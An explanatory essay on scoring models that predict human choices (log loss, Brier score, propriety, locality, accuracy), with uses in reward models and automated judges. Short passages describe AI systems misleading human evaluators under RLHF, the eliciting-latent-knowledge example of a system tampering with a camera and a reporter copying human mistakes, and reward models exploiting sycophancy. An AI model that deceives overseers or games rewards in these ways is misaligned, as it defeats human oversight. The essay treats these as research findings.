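# Log-likelihood, accuracy and calibration in testing models that predict human choices

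## What a model of human judgement predicts

A model of human judgement forecasts what a person will choose or how they will judge something. Economists and psychologists build such models to study how people decide. AI developers build them because asking people what they think of an AI system's output is slow and expensive, and a model's forecasts can replace some of those questions. Both uses require testing the forecasts against what people did, and three scores are common. The log-likelihood depends on how much probability the model gave to the choices people made. Accuracy is the share of cases in which the model's top guess was right. Calibration is the agreement between the model's stated probabilities and observed frequencies. If a model is well calibrated, about 70% of the choices it rates at 70% happen.

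These scores can disagree about which of two models is better. To see why, it helps to define exactly what such a model predicts. Here, a *verdict* is one person's judgement or choice on one item, such as approving or rejecting a computer program. A *predictor* is a model that assigns a probability to each verdict the person could reach.

### The distribution and the top guess

For an item $x$, a predictor gives a number $p(y \mid x)$ to every possible verdict $y$. The numbers are never negative and they add up to one. Together they form the predictive distribution. The top guess is whichever verdict has the highest number, which mathematicians write as an argmax:

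$$\hat{y}(x) = \arg\max_{y} \; p(y \mid x)$$

If the only options are approve and reject, the top guess is "approve" whenever the probability of approval is above one half.

Behavioural game theory, the study of how people actually play strategic games, has a clean example of how much the argmax throws away. Wright and Leyton-Brown (2013), in *Predicting Human Behavior in Unrepeated, Simultaneous-Move Games*, compared several models of how people play one-shot games, using data from ten earlier studies. Each model takes a description of a game and returns a distribution over what the players will do. One ingredient in several of the models is the quantal response, the idea that people make a mistake more often when the mistake costs them less:

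$$p(a) = \frac{e^{\lambda u(a)}}{\sum_{a'} e^{\lambda u(a')}}$$

Here $u(a)$ is the payoff a player expects from action $a$, and $\lambda$ measures how sensitive the player is to differences in payoff. If two actions are worth 1 and 0, the formula gives the better action a probability of about 98% with $\lambda = 4$ and about 55% with $\lambda = 0.2$. The better action is the top guess for every $\lambda$ above zero, so counting correct top guesses cannot distinguish a model of people who nearly always take the better option from a model of people who choose almost at random. Wright and Leyton-Brown scored their models on the probability given to the observed play, rather than on accuracy, because all the models they considered make probabilistic predictions.

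The guess is the most probable choice in the distribution, and it does not determine the rest of the distribution. Approval probabilities of 0.55 and 0.99 both become "approve". Probabilities of 0.55 and 0.45 become opposite guesses, although they are nearly the same prediction about the reviewers.

### Whose verdict?

"Human judgement" can mean what one person will decide, what the majority of a panel will decide, or how decisions are distributed across a population. A model that predicts one of these well can predict another poorly.

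Some competitions already score predictions of individual labels separately from predictions of how labels are distributed. LeWiDi is a recurring contest in which research teams build models that learn from disagreement between annotators. In the 2025 edition, teams could predict the distribution of labels on each item, the label each annotator would give, or both (Leonardelli, Casola and colleagues, *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives*, 2025). For one item, four annotators rated how close "Have you seen an alien craft?" is to "Have you ever seen an alien?" on a scale from −5 to 5. They answered −1, −3, 5 and 4, so there was no majority, and the average, 1.25, matched none of their answers. The individual target is the number each annotator gave, and the distribution target assigns a probability of one quarter to each of the four numbers.

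A model can predict the distribution of verdicts by first predicting each annotator's verdict, as the three best-placed LeWiDi systems all did. Every annotator in their test data had also appeared in training, so it is less clear how well this approach would work for new annotators.

A little arithmetic shows how far apart the targets can be. Call the share of the relevant people who would approve an item its *approval rate*, and suppose it is 55%. For one reviewer drawn at random, the right probability of approval is 0.55. For a panel of $n$ reviewers, with $n$ odd and each drawn at random, the probability that a majority approves is

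$$\sum_{k=(n+1)/2}^{n} \binom{n}{k}\, 0.55^{k}\, 0.45^{\,n-k}$$

which comes to about 0.59 for five reviewers and about 0.84 for 101. A predictor that answers 0.55 when the question is about the panel of 101 has the approval rate exactly right and the forecast badly wrong. For a named reviewer the right answer could be almost anything. An approval rate of 55% is what one would see if every reviewer wavered, and also if 55% of them always approved such items and the rest never did.

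A perfect forecast of the majority's judgement can still mispredict individuals. *PERSONAJUDGE* (He, Qi and colleagues, 2026) reports 4,200 judgements from 32 trained annotators, who compared pairs of AI responses for helpfulness or harmlessness and could prefer either response or stay neutral. One of the paper's reference predictors was an oracle that knew the majority label of the three people who had judged each item. It matched the individual's own label 79.8% of the time on harmlessness and 76.7% on helpfulness. These figures are inflated because the individual being predicted was one of the three people whose labels determined the majority.

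In the same data, people answered "neutral" on harmlessness 43.9% of the time. Four language models that He and colleagues asked for judgements, without showing them examples of a person's past choices, did so between 0.9% and 2.3% of the time. Part of this gap could arise because a model's answer is only its most probable response (the argmax). A model that gave 40% to one response, 35% to the other and 25% to neutral on every item would never answer "neutral". The models may instead give neutrality almost no probability, and we can't tell which from the answers alone. *LLMs Capture Emotion Labels, Not Emotion Uncertainty* (2026), which treats both human and model judgements as distributions, reports a similar pattern for emotions, with models doing better on the label than on the spread of human opinion.

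The majority verdict also depends on which people are asked. *Whose Gold?* (2026) compares different pools of annotators and reports large disagreement between them on individual items, even where small leaderboards hide it. A claim that a model predicts "the human verdict" is therefore incomplete unless it specifies which humans.

### Predictors in the oversight of AI

Oversight here means people checking what AI systems do and correcting it, and predictors of human judgement enter it in a few forms.

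The most common is the *reward model*, a model that scores an AI system's outputs and that developers train on human comparisons. Developers then train the AI system towards outputs that score well, a method known as reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. In the usual version, which goes back to Bradley and Terry's 1952 work on paired comparisons, the gap between two scores fixes the probability that a person prefers response A to response B:

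$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

This is the quantal response again, with two options and $\lambda = 1$. A gap of 4 means a 98% chance that the person prefers A, and a gap of 0.2 means 55%. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (2026) objects that a standard reward model gives each response one fixed score and so misses the uncertainty in human preferences. The objection is fair about single scores, but the gap between two scores gives a probability, which one can test like any other.

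An *automated judge* is a language model that takes the place of a human rater. It usually returns only a verdict, so a tester who wants a distribution has to get one some other way, for instance by asking the same question many times. Published checks tend to compare the judge's verdicts with human verdicts. In *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), six annotators each labelled 30 model responses for violations of a rubric. The automated judge agreed with the annotators 86.7% of the time, and pairs of annotators agreed with each other 88.9% of the time.

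A model can also predict what a particular checker would decide, such as whether a reviewer would approve a code change, or which side would win a debate in which two AI systems argue for opposite answers before a human judge. Such predictions could help decide which items people should check themselves. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) describes a similar model, a reward model for a reading-comprehension task that imitates human evaluations of an answer together with an argument for it. The answer and the argument are much of what a debate judge has to weigh.

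### Approval and truth

A model of human judgement predicts what people will decide, not whether they will be right. If 98% of reviewers would approve a program despite a subtle bug, a predicted approval probability of 0.98 is correct.

Wen and colleagues distinguish between an output's correctness, the rating a person with limited time gives it, and the rating from an automatic stand-in for that person, which developers use in training. In their programming task, a program was correct if it passed all of its unit tests, about 34 on average. The human evaluators had ten minutes per program and mostly wrote a couple of simple tests of their own, so Wen and colleagues built a stand-in that approves any program that passes the two simplest tests. Its correlation with the human ratings was 0.59, close to the 0.63 between one human's ratings and another's. Correctness predicted the human ratings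 less well, with a correlation of 0.49.

That paper's headline claim, that RLHF makes models more convincing to people without making them more correct, is in dispute. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll trace much of the result to bugs in the training set-up. They corrected one of the experiments and found no support for the original claim, although they call their evidence partial in the full post. The correlations come from the original human study, so they deserve some caution too, but the distinction between the three quantities does not depend on them.

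Reviewers' errors can also be systematic. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) cites an analysis of existing preference data in which people tended to prefer responses that matched the user's views. *Rectifying Shortcut Behaviors in Preference-based Reward Learning* (2025) lists length, tone and sycophancy among the features that reward models can come to rely on. A predictor meant to forecast approval should learn the biases that real reviewers have, but not patterns that held only in the training data.

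*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes how training on human judgements can reward a model for copying human mistakes. In its example, an AI system guards a diamond by searching for plans whose predicted camera footage people would approve of. Some plans leave the diamond on the pedestal, while others replace it with a fake or tamper with the camera, and the footage may look identical. The developers then add a component that answers questions about what is really happening, and train it on human answers. It could become a "direct translator", which reports what people *should* believe given what the system has inferred, or a "human simulator", which reports what people *would* believe after watching the footage. Both give the same answers wherever the human labels are right, so those labels cannot distinguish them, but the human simulator fits the wrong labels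 better. Likewise, if the test data are human verdicts, a predictor that copies people's mistakes will outscore one that avoids them.

Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026) point out in *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* that when a model and a human label differ, the model may be wrong, the human may be wrong, or the text and the coding rules may allow more than one reading. They had 13 language models and three human coders (themselves) classify texts from 14 political science studies. The models disagreed with one another mostly on the texts that also divided the humans. Ambiguous texts could produce this pattern, but so could hard texts on which everyone makes mistakes. Clarifying a vague set of coding rules raised agreement, however, which suggests that ambiguity was part of the problem. Where several readings are defensible, there may be no single right label, and the distribution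 of labels is then a sensible target in its own right. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026) takes this approach, using the observed distribution of human labels as its target instead of a hidden true label.

### A worked case

The arithmetic from here on uses a small invented example. Reviewers approve or reject items. Half of the items are clear, and 98% of reviewers would approve any one of them. The other half are contested, with an approval rate of 55%. The overall approval rate is therefore 76.5%. Each verdict comes from one reviewer drawn at random, and there are enough verdicts that the observed frequencies match these rates.

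Four predictors state a probability of approval for each kind of item:

| Predictor | Clear items (true rate 0.98) | Contested items (true rate 0.55) | Top guess, clear / contested |
|---|---|---|---|
| True-rate | 0.98 | 0.55 | approve / approve |
| Slightly wrong | 0.98 | 0.45 | approve / reject |
| Overconfident | 0.99 | 0.99 | approve / approve |
| Base-rate | 0.765 | 0.765 | approve / approve |

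The true-rate predictor gives each item its exact approval rate. The slightly wrong predictor differs from it only on contested items, where its prediction is ten percentage points away and on the other side of one half. The overconfident predictor assigns every item a probability of approval close to one. The base-rate predictor assigns every item the overall approval rate.

Agreement can be lower in real data than in the worked case, where five reviewers drawn at random would all agree on about 49% of the items. All five annotators agreed on only about 25% of the conversations they rated for *Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts* (2026), though they had more than two labels to choose from, which makes unanimity harder.

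## Log-likelihood and proper scoring rules

Comparing the four predictors requires a *scoring rule*, a function $S(p, y)$ that assigns a number to a predictive distribution $p$ and an observed verdict $y$. A predictor's score on a test set is usually the average of $S$ over the verdicts in that set. Some authors define scores so that higher is better, but here lower is better.

The *log loss* of a verdict is

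$$S_{\log}(p, y) = -\ln p(y),$$

the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the predictor gave to what happened. If a predictor gives approval 0.98, the penalty is 0.02 when the reviewer approves and 3.91 when the reviewer rejects. At 0.55 the penalties are 0.60 and 0.80. For a reward model, a comparison that the person decided in favour of response A costs $\ln(1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)})$. With a gap of 4 between the two scores, that comes to 0.018 if the person preferred A and 4.018 if the person preferred B. The average log loss goes by several other names, including negative log-likelihood, cross-entropy (in machine learning) and ignorance score (in meteorology).

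The *Brier score* is the squared gap between the predicted probability of approval and the outcome, with approval counting as 1 and rejection as 0:

$$S_{\text{Brier}}(p, y) = (p - y)^2$$

Here $p$ is the probability that the predictor gives to "approve". The meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed the score in 1950. His original version adds up the squared gaps for every option, so with two options it is twice as large as the single-term version used here. Anyone comparing published Brier scores should check which version each paper uses.

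### Why some scores reward false confidence

Waghmare and Ziegel (2025) recount in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* that Brier wanted a score that a dishonest forecaster could not "play". A forecaster can play a score that averages the probabilities a predictor gave to the verdicts that occurred and ranks the highest average first. In the worked case, the true-rate predictor, which has every approval rate exactly right, averages 0.733. The overconfident predictor, which gives approval a 99% probability on every item, averages 0.760 and so ranks higher.

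If the approval rate is $q$ and the predictor states $p$, the expected average probability given to the actual outcome is $qp + (1-q)(1-p)$. This is a straight line in $p$ that slopes upwards whenever $q$ is above one half, so the predictor then scores best by stating $p = 1$. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, call this rule the linear score and reject it "despite its intuitive appeal". They find a similar flaw in a criterion that statisticians use to choose between models, which adds a forecast's variance to its squared error. A forecaster does best on it by hiding all uncertainty and stating a single value.

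The property that these rules lack is *propriety*. Write $S(p, q)$ for the expected penalty of stating $p$ when the true probabilities are $q$:

$$S(p, q) = \sum_y q(y)\, S(p, y)$$

A scoring rule is *proper* if $S(q, q) \le S(p, q)$ for every $p$ and $q$, so that no prediction has a better expected score than the true probability $q$. It is *strictly proper* if every other prediction has a worse expected score. John McCarthy first stated the idea clearly in 1956. Accuracy is proper but not strictly proper. On an item with an approval rate of 55%, a predictor has the same expected accuracy whether it states 0.55 or 0.99.

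The true probabilities depend on whether the predictor sees only the item or also which reviewer will judge it. In both cases, a proper score averaged over all inputs is lowest when the predictor states the true distribution of outcomes for each input, which follows from a theorem in Waghmare and Ziegel.

### The log loss is strictly proper

Take one item with approval rate $q$, strictly between 0 and 1, and let the predictor state $p$. Its expected log loss is

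$$L(p) = -q \ln p - (1-q)\ln(1-p).$$

Differentiating with respect to $p$ gives

$$L'(p) = -\frac{q}{p} + \frac{1-q}{1-p} = \frac{p-q}{p(1-p)}.$$

The denominator is positive, so the slope has the same sign as $p - q$. The expected loss falls until $p$ reaches $q$ and rises afterwards, and $p = q$ is therefore the only minimum. For the Brier score the expansion is even shorter:

$$q(1-p)^2 + (1-q)p^2 = q(1-q) + (p-q)^2$$

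The first term on the right does not depend on the prediction, and the second is zero only when the prediction is right.

The log loss splits in a similar way for any number of options. Adding and subtracting $\ln q(y)$ inside the expectation gives

$$-\sum_y q(y)\ln p(y) = \underbrace{-\sum_y q(y)\ln q(y)}_{H(q)} + \underbrace{\sum_y q(y)\ln\frac{q(y)}{p(y)}}_{D(q\,\|\,p)}.$$

The first part, $H(q)$, is the Shannon *entropy* of the verdicts, which measures how unpredictable they are even to someone who knows the true probabilities. It is zero when everyone gives the same verdict, and for two options it peaks at $\ln 2 \approx 0.693$ when reviewers split evenly. The second part is the *Kullback-Leibler divergence* from the truth to the prediction, which is the increase in expected log loss from predicting $p$ instead of $q$.

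The divergence is never negative. For any positive number $x$, $\ln x \le x - 1$, with equality only at $x = 1$. Putting $x = p(y)/q(y)$ and summing over the verdicts that can occur,

$$-D(q\,\|\,p) = \sum_y q(y)\ln\frac{p(y)}{q(y)} \;\le\; \sum_y \big(p(y) - q(y)\big) \;\le\; 0.$$

Both inequalities become equalities only if $p$ and $q$ agree everywhere, which proves strict propriety for any finite set of verdicts.

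The order of the arguments matters because $D(q\,\|\,p)$ and $D(p\,\|\,q)$ generally differ. Log loss penalizes unwarranted confidence more heavily than unwarranted doubt. Predicting 0.99 when the true probability is 0.55 gives a divergence of 1.39, while predicting 0.55 when the true probability is 0.99 gives 0.54.

### The four predictors scored

Each overall figure below is the average of the figures for clear and contested items. The last row is for a coin flip, which gives approval a probability of 0.5 on every item.

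| Predictor | Log loss, clear items | Log loss, contested items | Log loss, overall | Brier score, overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True-rate | 0.098 | 0.688 | 0.393 | 0.134 |
| Slightly wrong | 0.098 | 0.708 | 0.403 | 0.139 |
| Overconfident | 0.102 | 2.078 | 1.090 | 0.230 |
| Base-rate | 0.291 | 0.799 | 0.545 | 0.180 |
| Coin flip | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0.250 |

The true-rate predictor's loss of 0.393 is equal to the entropy of the verdicts, so nobody who sees only the items can expect to do better. The slightly wrong predictor's loss is only 0.010 higher. A gap this small is hard to detect with little data. If verdicts are sampled at random from the worked case, it takes about 800 of them for the expected gap to reach twice its standard error.

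The overconfident predictor is nearly as good as the true-rate predictor on the clear items. Almost all of its excess loss comes from contested items, where 45% of verdicts are rejections and each rejection incurs a loss of 4.61.

The two scores rank one pair in the table differently. The coin flip has a much better log loss than the overconfident predictor but a worse Brier score, 0.250 against 0.230. Both scores are strictly proper, but this guarantees only that the true probabilities get the best expected score. Waghmare and Ziegel point out that proper scores can rank imperfect forecasters differently even with unlimited data, and conclude that the choice of score should depend on the application.

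The disagreement comes from how each score prices an error near certainty. For the Brier score, a prediction that is ten percentage points too low costs an extra 0.010 at any approval rate. For the log loss, stating 0.45 when the truth is 0.55 costs an extra 0.020, while stating 0.88 when the truth is 0.98 costs 0.070. A useful approximation for small errors is

$$D(q\,\|\,p) \approx \frac{(p-q)^2}{2q(1-q)},$$

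and the denominator shrinks as $q$ approaches 0 or 1. The difference between 98% and 88% approval is a factor of six in the rejection rate, and the log loss registers it as a larger error than the difference between 55% and 45%. Taken to the limit, the same feature makes the penalty infinite when a predictor rules out a verdict that then occurs, which is a standard objection to the score.

### Where proper scores come from

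One theorem describes all proper scoring rules, including the log and Brier scores. Leonard Savage published a version in 1971 for outcomes with finitely many possible values, following McCarthy's earlier work. Gneiting and Raftery made that version rigorous and extended it to general outcomes. They count high scores as good, so they build each score from a convex function $G$. For penalties, where low scores are good, the corresponding function $H = -G$ is concave, meaning its graph bends downwards like an arch.

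With two options, and leaving technical conditions aside, a score is proper exactly when some concave function $H$ on the interval from 0 to 1 gives its two penalties:

$$S(p, 1) = H(p) + (1-p)H'(p), \qquad S(p, 0) = H(p) - pH'(p)$$

It is strictly proper exactly when $H$ is strictly concave, so that the arch has no straight stretches. (At a corner, where $H$ has no derivative, the slope of any line that touches the arch from above can stand in for $H'$.)

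A picture makes the theorem plausible. If the true approval rate is $q$, the expected penalty for stating $p$ is

$$q\,S(p,1) + (1-q)\,S(p,0) = H(p) + (q-p)H'(p).$$

The right-hand side is the tangent to the arch at $p$, evaluated at $q$. Tangents to an arch lie on or above it, so the expected penalty is at least $H(q)$, and it equals $H(q)$ when $p = q$. The vertical distance between the tangent and the arch at $q$ is the extra expected penalty from predicting $p$ when the true probability is $q$.

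The converse also holds. For a fixed prediction $p$, the expected penalty under any score is a straight line in $q$. If the score is proper, the line for $p = q$ is the lowest at each $q$. The minimum of a collection of straight lines is always concave, so for every proper score, the expected penalty of a truthful predictor is a concave function of $q$.

Choosing the arch determines the score. Take the entropy, $H(p) = -p\ln p - (1-p)\ln(1-p)$, whose slope is $\ln(1-p) - \ln p$. Then

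$$S(p,1) = -p\ln p - (1-p)\ln(1-p) + (1-p)\big[\ln(1-p) - \ln p\big] = -\ln p,$$

and the same steps give $S(p,0) = -\ln(1-p)$. This is the log loss. Now take $H(p) = p(1-p)$, the variance of a yes-or-no outcome, whose slope is $1 - 2p$. Then

$$S(p,1) = p(1-p) + (1-p)(1-2p) = (1-p)^2, \qquad S(p,0) = p(1-p) - p(1-2p) = p^2,$$

which is the Brier score. Accuracy fits in as well. Its arch, if one counts errors as penalties, is a tent: $H(p)$ is whichever of $p$ and $1-p$ is smaller. The sides of the tent are straight, so the tangent at 0.55 is also the tangent at 0.99, and the score can't tell those two predictions apart.

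Each strictly concave function gives a strictly proper score, so there are infinitely many such scores, and choosing one requires a criterion besides propriety. Each score is also equivalent to a weighted mixture of yes-or-no decisions, which matters when predictions guide decisions about what people check.

### Locality

The log loss depends only on the probability the model assigned to the verdict that occurred. Statisticians call a score with this property *local*. Locality restricts the choice of score only when there are three or more options, because with two, the probability of approval determines the probability of rejection.

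Suppose annotators can prefer response A, prefer response B or stay neutral, as in the *PERSONAJUDGE* data, and one annotator prefers A. Three predictors had assigned the probabilities below. The Brier score here is the version that sums over all the options.

| Prefers A | Prefers B | Neutral | Log loss | Brier score (summed) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.693 | 0.375 |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.00 | 0.693 | 0.500 |
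| 0.45 | 0.275 | 0.275 | 0.799 | 0.454 |

The predictors in the top two rows gave A the same probability, so their log losses are equal. Their Brier scores differ because they divided the remaining half differently between the two verdicts that did not occur. The predictor in the bottom row gave A a lower probability than the predictor in the middle row, but has a better Brier score.

Du (2020), in *Beyond Strictly Proper Scoring Rules*, objects that non-local scores such as the Brier score can produce "unfortunate" evaluations, in which a predictor loses to another that gave the actual outcome a lower probability. Du recommends including the log score in every evaluation of probabilistic forecasts. A single outcome is weak grounds for the objection, since the Brier score is still strictly proper and, over many outcomes, still scores the true probabilities best. But such a result is awkward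 to explain.

A tester who wants both propriety and locality has essentially no choice left when there are three or more options. *Proper local scoring rules on discrete sample spaces* (2011) credits the result to José Bernardo's work of 1979. For smooth scores the proof takes a few lines. Let the penalty for verdict $i$ be $\ell_i(p_i)$, a function of that verdict's probability alone. Propriety requires the sum $\sum_i q_i\,\ell_i(p_i)$ to be lowest at $p = q$, subject to the probabilities adding up to one. By the method of Lagrange multipliers, at that point

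$$q_1\,\ell_1'(q_1) = q_2\,\ell_2'(q_2) = q_3\,\ell_3'(q_3),$$

and this has to hold for every possible $q$. Now keep $q_1$ fixed and move probability from the third verdict to the second. The left-hand expression stays the same, so $q_2\,\ell_2'(q_2)$ must stay the same while $q_2$ changes. A function for which $x\,\ell'(x)$ is constant is a logarithm, and so each penalty has the form

$$\ell_i(x) = -c\ln x + d_i, \qquad c \ge 0.$$

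Strict propriety requires $c$ to be positive. The constants $c$ and $d_i$ don't depend on the prediction, so they don't change how predictors rank. The argument fails with two options because fixing $q_1$ also fixes $q_2$, so there is no probability left to move.

Bernardo defended locality by arguing that only the probability a scientist gives to the true value should count when judging the scientist's conclusions. Gneiting and Raftery call this "subject to debate" and note that atmospheric scientists have preferred scores that give credit for near misses. Whether locality is desirable probably depends on the verdicts being predicted. It does little harm when the verdicts are approve, reject and neutral, which have no obvious distances between them. On a rating scale from −5 to 5, like the one in the LeWiDi contest, a predictor that expected a 4 from an annotator who answered 5 came closer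 than one that expected −5, but the log loss counts only the probability each predictor gave to 5.

### Likelihood ratios and code length

Multiplying the probabilities that a predictor gave to each of $n$ verdicts gives its *likelihood*. The logarithm turns the product into a sum, so the log loss is the same quantity on another scale:

$$\text{log loss} = -\frac{1}{n}\ln \prod_{i=1}^{n} p(y_i \mid x_i)$$

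If two predictors have average log losses $L_1$ and $L_2$ on the same $n$ verdicts, the first gave the whole data set a probability $e^{\,n(L_2 - L_1)}$ times as high as the second did. For the true-rate and slightly wrong predictors, whose losses differ by 0.010, this ratio is about 2.7 after 100 verdicts and about 23,000 after 1,000. For the true-rate and base-rate predictors, it is about four million after 100 verdicts. By Bayes' theorem, the likelihood ratio is also the factor by which the evidence should change a person's odds between two hypotheses about the verdicts.

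These ratios are calculated by multiplying across verdicts, which assumes that the verdicts are independent once the predictor has stated its probabilities. Real test sets often contain many verdicts from one reviewer, or several on one item, and multiplying then exaggerates the strength of the evidence. The average loss still estimates each predictor's performance per verdict, but with more uncertainty than the same number of independent verdicts would give.

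Log-likelihood is also used to fit models. The parameter values that minimise the average log loss on a set of data are the maximum-likelihood estimates. Fitting and testing on the same data would favour flexible models, which can fit chance patterns in a particular sample. Wright and Leyton-Brown therefore fitted each model by maximum likelihood on one part of their games data and compared the models by their likelihood on another part, repeating this with different splits.

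Wright and Leyton-Brown also used the likelihood to find which parameter values the data support. One model of strategic thinking has a single parameter, the average number of reasoning steps people perform, and an influential earlier paper had recommended setting it to 1.5. Wright and Leyton-Brown combined the likelihood with prior beliefs and got a 99% interval of 0.51 to 0.59.

Parts of cognitive science have been slow to adopt likelihood. In *Fitting, Evaluating, and Comparing Cognitive Architecture Models Using Likelihood*, Stocco, Mitsopoulos and colleagues (2024) looked at 15 recent journal papers that used ACT-R, a widely used software framework for simulating human thought, and found that none evaluated its models by likelihood. Most such work measures how close a model's outputs are to the data, using correlation or mean squared error. Stocco and colleagues object that squared error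 treats every observation as equally reliable, so a few noisy points can pull the fit away from the rest of the data. It also depends on the units of measurement, which makes it hard to combine, say, response times with choices.

Log-likelihood is hard to compute directly for many simulations because they produce a response without its probability. Stocco and colleagues suggest running the model repeatedly and estimating the probabilities from its outputs. A response that never appears in the sample would then get a probability of zero, as it would with repeated questioning of an automated judge.

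In information theory, log loss can also be read as the length of a message. If a predictor's probabilities are used to design a code that stores a list of verdicts in as few bits as possible, the best code uses about $-\log_2 p(y)$ bits for a verdict with probability $p(y)$, so likely verdicts get short codewords and unlikely ones get long codewords. Log loss in base 2 is therefore the number of bits per verdict, and the Kullback-Leibler divergence is the number of extra bits per verdict that result from designing the code around the wrong probabilities.

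Recording 1,000 approve-or-reject verdicts without any prediction takes 1,000 bits. In the worked case, encoding them takes about 567 bits with the true-rate predictor and about 787 with the base-rate predictor. With the overconfident predictor it takes about 1,572 bits, which is worse than using no predictor.

### Log loss in published results

Papers report log-likelihood in several forms. Some give the total over all choices, which grows with the size of the test set, and some give the average. Natural logarithms are the most common, but some papers use base 2, and dividing a natural-log figure by $\ln 2$ converts it to base 2. Readers can check the units against the loss of a model that gives each of two options a probability of 0.5, which is 0.693 per choice in natural logarithms, 1 in base 2 and 0.301 in base 10.

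The average log loss $L$, in natural logarithms, is easier to read as the *geometric-mean probability*, $e^{-L}$. A predictor that gave this probability to every verdict that occurred would have the same likelihood. The geometric mean ranks predictors exactly as the log loss does, unlike the ordinary mean, on which the overconfident predictor scored best. The two means can rank predictors differently because one very small probability lowers a product much more than it lowers a sum.

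*McFadden's pseudo-R-squared* compares a predictor's loss with that of a reference, or null, model:

$$R^2_{\text{McF}} = 1 - \frac{L_{\text{model}}}{L_{\text{null}}}$$

The value is 1 for a predictor that gave probability 1 to everything that happened, 0 for one that only matches the reference, and negative for one that does worse. The name invites a comparison with the R-squared of ordinary regression, but this is a proportional reduction in log loss and not a share of variance explained. Its size depends heavily on the reference, as the worked case shows:

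| Predictor | Total log loss, 1,000 verdicts | Bits per verdict | Geometric-mean probability | Pseudo-R², base-rate reference | Pseudo-R², coin-flip reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True-rate | 393 | 0.567 | 0.675 | 0.279 | 0.433 |
| Slightly wrong | 403 | 0.582 | 0.668 | 0.261 | 0.418 |
| Overconfident | 1,090 | 1.572 | 0.336 | −0.999 | −0.572 |
| Base-rate | 545 | 0.787 | 0.580 | 0 | 0.213 |
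| Coin flip | 693 | 1.000 | 0.500 | −0.271 | 0 |

The base-rate predictor assigns the same probability to every item, yet its pseudo-R-squared is 0.213 when the reference is a coin flip. If a paper reports a pseudo-R-squared without naming the reference, readers cannot tell such a predictor from a useful one.

Luo, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *Random Exploration is Random*, report both the loss and the pseudo-R-squared, so a reader can work out the loss of the null model they compared against. They predicted how 1,392 people chose between two slot machines whose average payouts the players had to discover. A standard cognitive model had a loss of 0.5428 and a pseudo-R-squared of 0.2167. The best of seven neural networks had a loss of 0.4262 and a pseudo-R-squared of 0.3850. Dividing each loss by one minus its pseudo-R-squared gives a null loss of about 0.693 in both cases, which is the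 loss from giving each machine a probability of one half. A null model that used the overall rate at which people chose each machine would have nearly the same loss if they chose the two about equally often. The geometric mean of the probabilities assigned to people's actual choices was 0.58 for the cognitive model and 0.65 for the network.

A value of 0.385 is not directly comparable with the values of up to 0.81 reported in Marks and Vollberg (2026), *The psychophysics of affect in large language models*. Gneiting and Raftery warn that scores are directly comparable only when the forecasts cover the same situations, and dividing by a reference loss does not remove the problem. Marks and Vollberg had nine language models choose between gambles and sure amounts of money, then fitted economic models of choice to the results. The language models were often close to deterministic. Five of the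 nine took the gamble in at least 94% of cases where it had the higher expected value, and in at most 10% of cases where it had the lower. Choices this consistent have little entropy, so a good predictor can remove most of the loss. Luo and colleagues' players were less consistent, and the researchers argue that much of the inconsistency is random.

Dividing by a reference loss can even make a proper score improper. Pseudo-R-squared has the same form as the *skill scores* used in meteorology, which Gneiting and Raftery note are generally improper even when the underlying score is proper. On a single test set with one shared reference, the division doesn't change the ranking, because every predictor's loss has the same divisor. The problem arises when someone computes the ratio separately for many small groups, such as one per reviewer, and averages the results. If the reference comes from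 each group's own verdicts, groups that happen to be nearly unanimous have a small reference loss and so count for more in the average. When most verdicts are approvals, those groups are mostly the ones with unusually many approvals, so a predictor can improve its score by stating probabilities of approval somewhat above the true ones. Averaging the losses first and then taking a single ratio largely avoids this.

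## Accuracy and agreement with human verdicts

Accuracy is the share of verdicts that match a predictor's top guess. The equivalent penalty is the *zero-one loss*, which is 1 for a wrong guess and 0 for a right one. A predictor that gives approve and reject a probability of 0.5 each has no top guess. Dimitriadis, Gneiting and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers*, count such a case as half right, so a predictor that always gives 0.5 has an accuracy of 50%.

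Suppose the true probabilities for an item are $q$ and the predictor's top guess is $\hat{y}$. The next verdict matches the guess with probability $q(\hat{y})$, and no guess can do better than the largest of the true probabilities. The expected accuracy that the predictor loses on the item is therefore

$$\max_y q(y) - q(\hat{y}).$$

*Uncertainty Quantification with Proper Scoring Rules* (2025) derives the same expression for the excess zero-one loss, the counterpart of the Kullback-Leibler divergence for the log loss. This excess is zero for the true probabilities and for any other prediction with the same top option, which is why accuracy is proper but not strictly proper. With three options, predicting 0.34, 0.33 and 0.33 gives the same accuracy as predicting 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01.

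In the worked case, the true-rate, overconfident and base-rate predictors predict "approve" on every item and are right 76.5% of the time. The slightly wrong predictor predicts "reject" on contested items, where it is right 45% of the time instead of 55%, so its overall accuracy is 71.5%. It therefore has lower accuracy than the overconfident predictor, which gives a 99% chance of approval to items that 45% of reviewers reject. The slightly wrong predictor has a much better log loss, 0.403 compared with 1.090 for the overconfident predictor.

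Top guesses can also give a false picture of how often something will happen. Bob Carpenter, a developer of the statistical programming language Stan, recalled in a discussion published on Andrew Gelman's blog a researcher who was puzzled that their model of industrial failures predicted none. The highest failure probability it gave any part was about 0.2, so its top guess was always "no failure", but twenty parts with that probability would produce four failures on average. Similarly, the true-rate predictor never guesses "reject", although its probabilities imply 235 rejections in every 1,000 verdicts.

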